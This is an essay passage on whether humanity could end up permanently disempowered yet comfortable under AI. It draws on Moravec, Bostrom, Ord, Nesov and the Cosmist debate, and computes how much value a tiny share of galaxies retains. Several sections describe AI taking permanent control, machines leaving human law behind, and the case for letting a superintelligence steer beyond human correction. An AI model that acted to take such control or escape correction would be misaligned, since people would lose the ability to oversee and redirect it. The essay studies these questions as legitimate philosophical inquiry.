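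Children would suffer most from a community's decision to live without machine care. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children, some of whom might want to be pianists or astronauts. Parents in a community without machine care would decide whether a child with leukaemia got a cure that was available a few miles away. Courts today generally let an adult Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion but order one for her child if the child's life is in danger. A plural world could adopt the same rule, but somebody would then have to find out which children were ill, so the community would not be entirely outside the AI's care.

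## Would it matter if humanity reached the stars only as passengers?

A community that wanted to live without machine care would have more room around another star than on a farm beside an AI's hospital. But it would probably need machines to get there, and it couldn't count on leaving them behind. Arena's *The Silicon Man* says Elon Musk once told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that colonies on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. A friendly one could follow them too, and it would build far better ships than they could, so people might leave settling space to it.

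People could take part to different degrees. They might stay comfortably at home while AI settles the rest of the universe, or travel, as Ruth does, on ships that AI builds and steers. Or AI might do the engineering while people decide where the ships go and what happens when they arrive.

Greater wealth need not bring greater control. Ruth and her fellow passengers might enjoy the resources of a whole galaxy but have no say in what becomes of it, while people who stay at home might govern Earth completely and own nothing beyond it.

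### The retired parents

The roboticist Hans Moravec described in some detail how people might live if they stayed at home. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to work for people for a while, then leave to seek their fortunes in the wider universe, as children do, while humans, their aged parents, faded away. A passage from the book on organism.earth describes humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

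The human parents do much better in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994). Robots take over industry, and human voters tax the robot companies to pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Robots never get the vote. Engineers build the law into the companies' characters so that the companies have no desire to cheat. The companies compete to invent things that will please increasingly jaded customers, and they move their larger projects into the solar system because taxes on Earth are high and energy is cheap elsewhere.

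A person who wants to become much more than human has to leave as well. She gives up her pension, her vote and her legal standing as a human being, and in return gets enough money to set up a homestead in space, where no law binds her. Moravec called such emigrants "Exes", a term that also covers companies whose parent firms on Earth have failed. Exes redesign themselves, trade and merge, and they sometimes eat neighbours that fall behind. He thought people who had stayed too long on Earth before leaving might routinely be eaten.

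In his later book *Robot*, Moravec mused that people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). Kirkus Reviews described humanity's retirement as a long and graceful era before the machines replace us entirely, and said Moravec saw no problem with that.

Such a retirement is safe only if the children keep looking after their parents. Human voters would control Earth, but Moravec accepted that the inbuilt laws would matter less and less to orphaned companies in space, which would keep altering themselves without direction from voters. He suggested that law-abiding companies could defend the planet, but after a few centuries they might be a small, heavily taxed part of a much larger economy. He also expected Exes to behave decently, because beings that live practically for ever need a good reputation. That gives an Ex a reason to keep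 its word to the other Exes it does business with, but much less reason to look after retired humans who have nothing to sell.

If the machines are benevolent, the pensioners are safe. But the children still get the universe, and the parents get a garden.

### Whether comfort could be a catastrophe

In "Existential Risks" (2002), Nick Bostrom called a disaster existential if it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By either definition, an existential catastrophe could happen without killing anyone. Ord even allows for a dystopia that its inhabitants want, because they have misjudged what is good and settled for far less than they could have had. So even if Ruth tells a visitor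 that she is content, something terrible may still have happened.

The meaning of "potential" is less clear. Ord thinks of it roughly as the set of futures still open to humanity, and one simple way to measure it is by the best of those futures. Suppose a benevolent AI takes permanent control and builds the best future anybody could have built. By this measure, humanity has lost none of its potential, even though no human helped build that future. Someone who thinks of potential as what humanity can make of itself would say that humanity lost it when the AI took control.

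*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, but more automation alone would not qualify. The loss of influence has to be so extensive and lasting that it curtails humanity's future, and deciding whether it does requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Whether Ruth has any say in where civilisation is going is a question of fact, even if it is hard to measure, but whether her lack of a say is a catastrophe depends partly on how much good the future would still contain.

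### One galaxy in a billion

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks humanity may well end up comfortable but powerless, with a tiny share of the universe. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that AIs would need only slight goodwill towards us for this to happen. People who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses probably wouldn't let it die out if preserving it took few resources and posed little risk, and AIs that had learned from human writing might treat us the same way. The AIs would have no reason to farm people as we farm chickens, because people would produce nothing the AIs needed.

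One reader objected, borrowing a comparison from Yudkowsky, that for a superintelligence, leaving Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, and billionaires don't give that to everyone who wants it. Someone in the same discussion pointed out in reply that billionaires get countless requests, whereas there is only one humanity and it is conspicuous. Another reader thought the balance was too fragile, since AIs would let people die out if they cared slightly less and share real power with them if they cared slightly more.

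The last objection is awkward for anyone who imagines a truly benevolent AI, which would care about humans much more than slightly. An AI that acted only for the good of humans would give them everything they could use. It would leave them a small share only if it also had other aims, thought other minds had a claim to the rest, or thought people would gain nothing from having more.

Whether people would gain from having more depends on how value grows with resources. Following a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, Nesov estimates that ships from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If humanity keeps one in a billion, it has four galaxies. At a hundred billion stars each, that is 400 billion stars, or about 50 for every person alive today. The table compares the value of those four galaxies with that of all 4 billion, where *r* is the number of stars.

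| How value grows | Formula | Four galaxies as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the stars | *r* | 0.0000001% |
| By the same amount with every tenfold increase, starting from one star | log₁₀ *r* | 56% |
| Levelling off, with half the maximum at a billion stars | *r* / (*r* + 10⁹) | 99.75% |

The 56 per cent comes from counting tenfold steps up from a single star: four galaxies are 11.6 steps up, and all 4 billion are 20.6. With the same gift, humanity therefore loses practically everything, a bit less than half, or a quarter of one per cent, depending on how the loss is counted.

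Moravec's pensioners, who keep only the Sun, would have about a billionth of the maximum even by the last formula. Staying at home is harmless only if value levels off much sooner than it does in that formula. It might, since the Sun gives out roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today.

Most people's wants for themselves do level off. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about our possible duties to advanced civilisations elsewhere, Bostrom (2024) writes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Both offers are worth one galaxy on average, so someone who valued galaxies in strict proportion to their number would not care which she got. Hardly anybody would swap humanity's four galaxies for a one-in-500-million chance of getting all 4 billion, but she would, because that chance is worth eight galaxies on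 average.

But people's desires for themselves are a poor guide to how much good the galaxies could hold. A relief worker who has fed a thousand families doesn't think the next family matters less. If every extra galaxy could support more people living well, and each of their lives counts as much as the last, the total good keeps growing in proportion to the number of people.

One scale for grading the long-term future shows how large the disagreement is. A future is "Pretty Good" if it is at least as good as filling everything within reach with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. A "Strong Utopia" achieves at least 95 per cent of the value that was possible. Suppose people live wonderfully in their four galaxies and the AI fills the rest with machinery that feels nothing. If value grows in proportion, this future is graded "Conscious Meh", far short of "Pretty Good", unless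 those lives are about a billion times better than ours. If value levels off as in the last row of the table, it is a "Strong Utopia".

Nesov mentions another drawback, which matters even to people who want little. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so nobody with a small share of matter could ever become the equal of the AIs in charge. This would disappoint Yudkowsky, who hoped that humans would gradually become greater minds. A small share also runs out sooner once the stars have burned down.

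### Whose lives count

The total view in ethics holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. If only humans have wellbeing, and they could have filled the other galaxies with good lives, then losing those galaxies is about as bad as anything that could happen, even if the people who remain are happy.

On a person-affecting view, a future is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The people who might have lived in the other galaxies will never exist, so nobody has taken anything from them. Everyone alive today gets 50 stars. They may lose the chance to live for trillions of years or to become very large minds, but few people would feel cheated.

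These views also differ on whether to hurry. Nesov thinks most people argue about AI on the wrong timescale, because humanity could wait a thousand years and then get far more than a sliver. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. Waiting a thousand years would therefore lose around 800 galaxies out of 4 billion. On the total view, that is far better if the alternative is to give up all but four.

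Waiting would be terrible for people alive now. Bostrom estimates that around 60 million people die each year, which would add up to 60 billion over the thousand years. Nesov doubts that many advocates of speed really put the living first, since hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, in which a company freezes the dead in the hope that later technology can restore them. One of his readers hadn't signed up because, the reader thought, whoever woke up might be more like a twin than the same person, a concern that has nothing to do with indifference to death.

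The discussion so far has assigned no value to the AI's galaxies, which may be a mistake. If the AIs have experiences and live well, a universe full of them is very good on the total view, and it hardly matters whether humans have four galaxies or four thousand. Even a 1 per cent chance that a galaxy of AIs is as good as a galaxy of people adds ten million times as much expected value as humanity's whole share. But if the AIs suffer, it would be better for their galaxies to be empty.

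Someone who holds the total view should therefore worry less about how much humanity keeps than about what life is like for the machines that get the rest. On a person-affecting view, AIs that don't exist yet, like unborn humans, have no complaint if nobody creates them. Once they do exist, they have interests like anyone else, and people who demanded more galaxies might be taking them from those AIs.

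### Children or cuckoos

Some people would be glad to hand the settling of space over to AI. An article in Mindplex on whether humans should settle space distinguishes "Terrans", who put the good of humanity first, from "Cosmists", who care more about the flourishing of intelligence and life throughout the universe. The names come from Hugo de Garis's book *The Artilect War* (2005), which foresees a war between the two sides that kills billions. The writer sides with the Cosmists and hopes to avoid the war. He is too old to go to space himself, but he would like his descendants to go and doesn't much mind whether they are organic. He expects most of them to leave for the stars, let humans keep the solar system, and maintain a kind of embassy there for anyone who wants to follow as an uploaded mind.

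Arena suggests that building superintelligence might be the purpose of the human species. The essay starts from Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a similar idea from a dinner in Silicon Valley, where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

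The comparison with children is somewhat persuasive. Parents are usually pleased when their children outdo them, and a father whose daughter emigrates to Australia and does well there doesn't feel that her success came at his expense. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Arena adds that today's AI learns from vast amounts of human writing, so its successors may not be so alien.

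But raising something doesn't make it an heir, since a reed warbler will also wear itself out feeding a cuckoo chick. An heir to humanity would have to carry on something that people value, and being built by human engineers or trained on human data doesn't guarantee that. Moravec's own account gives some reason for doubt, because the Exes compete to survive, and whatever helps them do so will spread whether or not their makers would have approved. Children also normally take over because their parents grow old and die, but if the ship can keep Ruth alive for centuries, she has no need to step aside.

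Arena discusses a case from Nozick in which people discover that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist, but few would accept it as the meaning of their lives. The essay argues that building superintelligence would be a better purpose because it is grand, connected with ordinary human life, and possibly good. Whether it is good depends on what the superintelligence does. If it filled the galaxies with something worthless, humanity's purpose would be little better than being food.

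The Mindplex article also cites the writer Howard Bloom, who expects people to live within an AI civilisation as bacteria live in the human gut, comfortably and usefully. Those bacteria are passengers too, with no say in where we go. But we have a reason to keep them healthy because they digest our food, whereas a superintelligence would need nothing from Ruth.

Ruth might hope to have more influence by merging with an AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and another Cosmist, thinks this would make little sense with a mind so much greater, and compares it to combining a human brain with a cockroach's brain or a bacterium. The Mindplex writer answers that a small mind can shape a large one, as the child he once was shaped the adult he became. That comparison is more hopeful, but a child has years to grow into the adult. If Ruth joined a mind that had finished growing, she might have almost no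 influence on it.

### Who should steer

If the future could hold far more value than humanity alone would ever create, it matters a great deal who decides how to use it. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one. A world of peace, freedom and plenty could still miss most of its possible value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. They suggest that a future's value may be closer to the product of several factors than to their sum. If so, a civilisation that gets five factors half right achieves only about 3 per cent of the value it could have (0.5⁵).

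That standard will seem absurdly demanding to anyone who thinks value levels off early. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this makes the target easy to hit, because the value of good things might level off while the harm from bad things keeps adding up. A few terrible galaxies could then spoil a future with billions of pleasant ones.

If a good future is a narrow target, there is reason to let a superintelligence steer, since a committee of ordinary people would probably miss it. But the narrowness also makes this dangerous, because an AI with a slightly wrong idea of the good would miss the target everywhere at once. Human control helps only if people would notice the mistake and could still correct it.

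Mistakes would be much harder to correct on distant ships than on the *Axiom*. If a ship left a year ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, an order sent by radio today would take 99 years to catch up with it. Some of the most distant ships would never get the order, because space would be expanding too fast. People who wanted to direct the settlement of the universe would mostly have to do it before launch, by giving ships instructions that might have to last for billions of years, far longer than the seven-century-old order that got AUTO into trouble.

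Sensible directors would therefore give the ships good judgement instead of detailed orders, and from then on the ships would be steering. If people had chosen the ships' aims and understood the choice, they would still have done something Ruth never did. But either way, their great-grandchildren would be passengers on a course somebody else had set.

People could put off some of the choice. AI might settle nearby stars first and claim distant galaxies without using them, while people took a few thousand years to think about how to use them. It could also enforce a few rules everywhere, such as a ban on cruelty, and let each settlement decide the rest. Humans might then miss the best future, but they would be less likely to repeat one mistake 4 billion times.

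### Guests of a cosmic host

All this assumes that the galaxies are free for humans and their machines to divide. Bostrom thinks we are probably not alone. The universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains civilisations far more advanced than ours. Someone may be simulating our world, or there may be a God. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever has the most influence over the whole of existence.

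The members of this host might have worked out norms for living together, as countries have. They might do so without meeting, if each could predict how the others would reason. Bostrom thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. Similarly, a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if all the others have asked for that, even if he is strong enough to shut it. We should therefore build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, modest and cooperative, rather than one that takes everything it can on our behalf. Good citizens may perhaps use some of what they control for their own purposes, but they don't get to decide how much.

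If Bostrom is right, it might be good manners for humanity to keep only a few galaxies. But nobody knows what the norms are, or whether anyone exists to hold them. He expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working them out. This would give people another reason to let it take charge, though they would have to trust its conclusions. The host might equally tell it that we deserve more than it had planned to give us.

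His argument also concerns what Earth's civilisation owes to others, so it doesn't settle how people and their own machines should divide Earth's portion. People could agree that Earth should take only a small portion without agreeing to give that portion to their machines.

If four galaxies were nearly as good as 4 billion, humanity would lose very little by settling for four. On the total view, that choice could mean losing billions of galaxies of good lives, unless whoever got the other galaxies, alien or machine, lived there at least as well as people would have.
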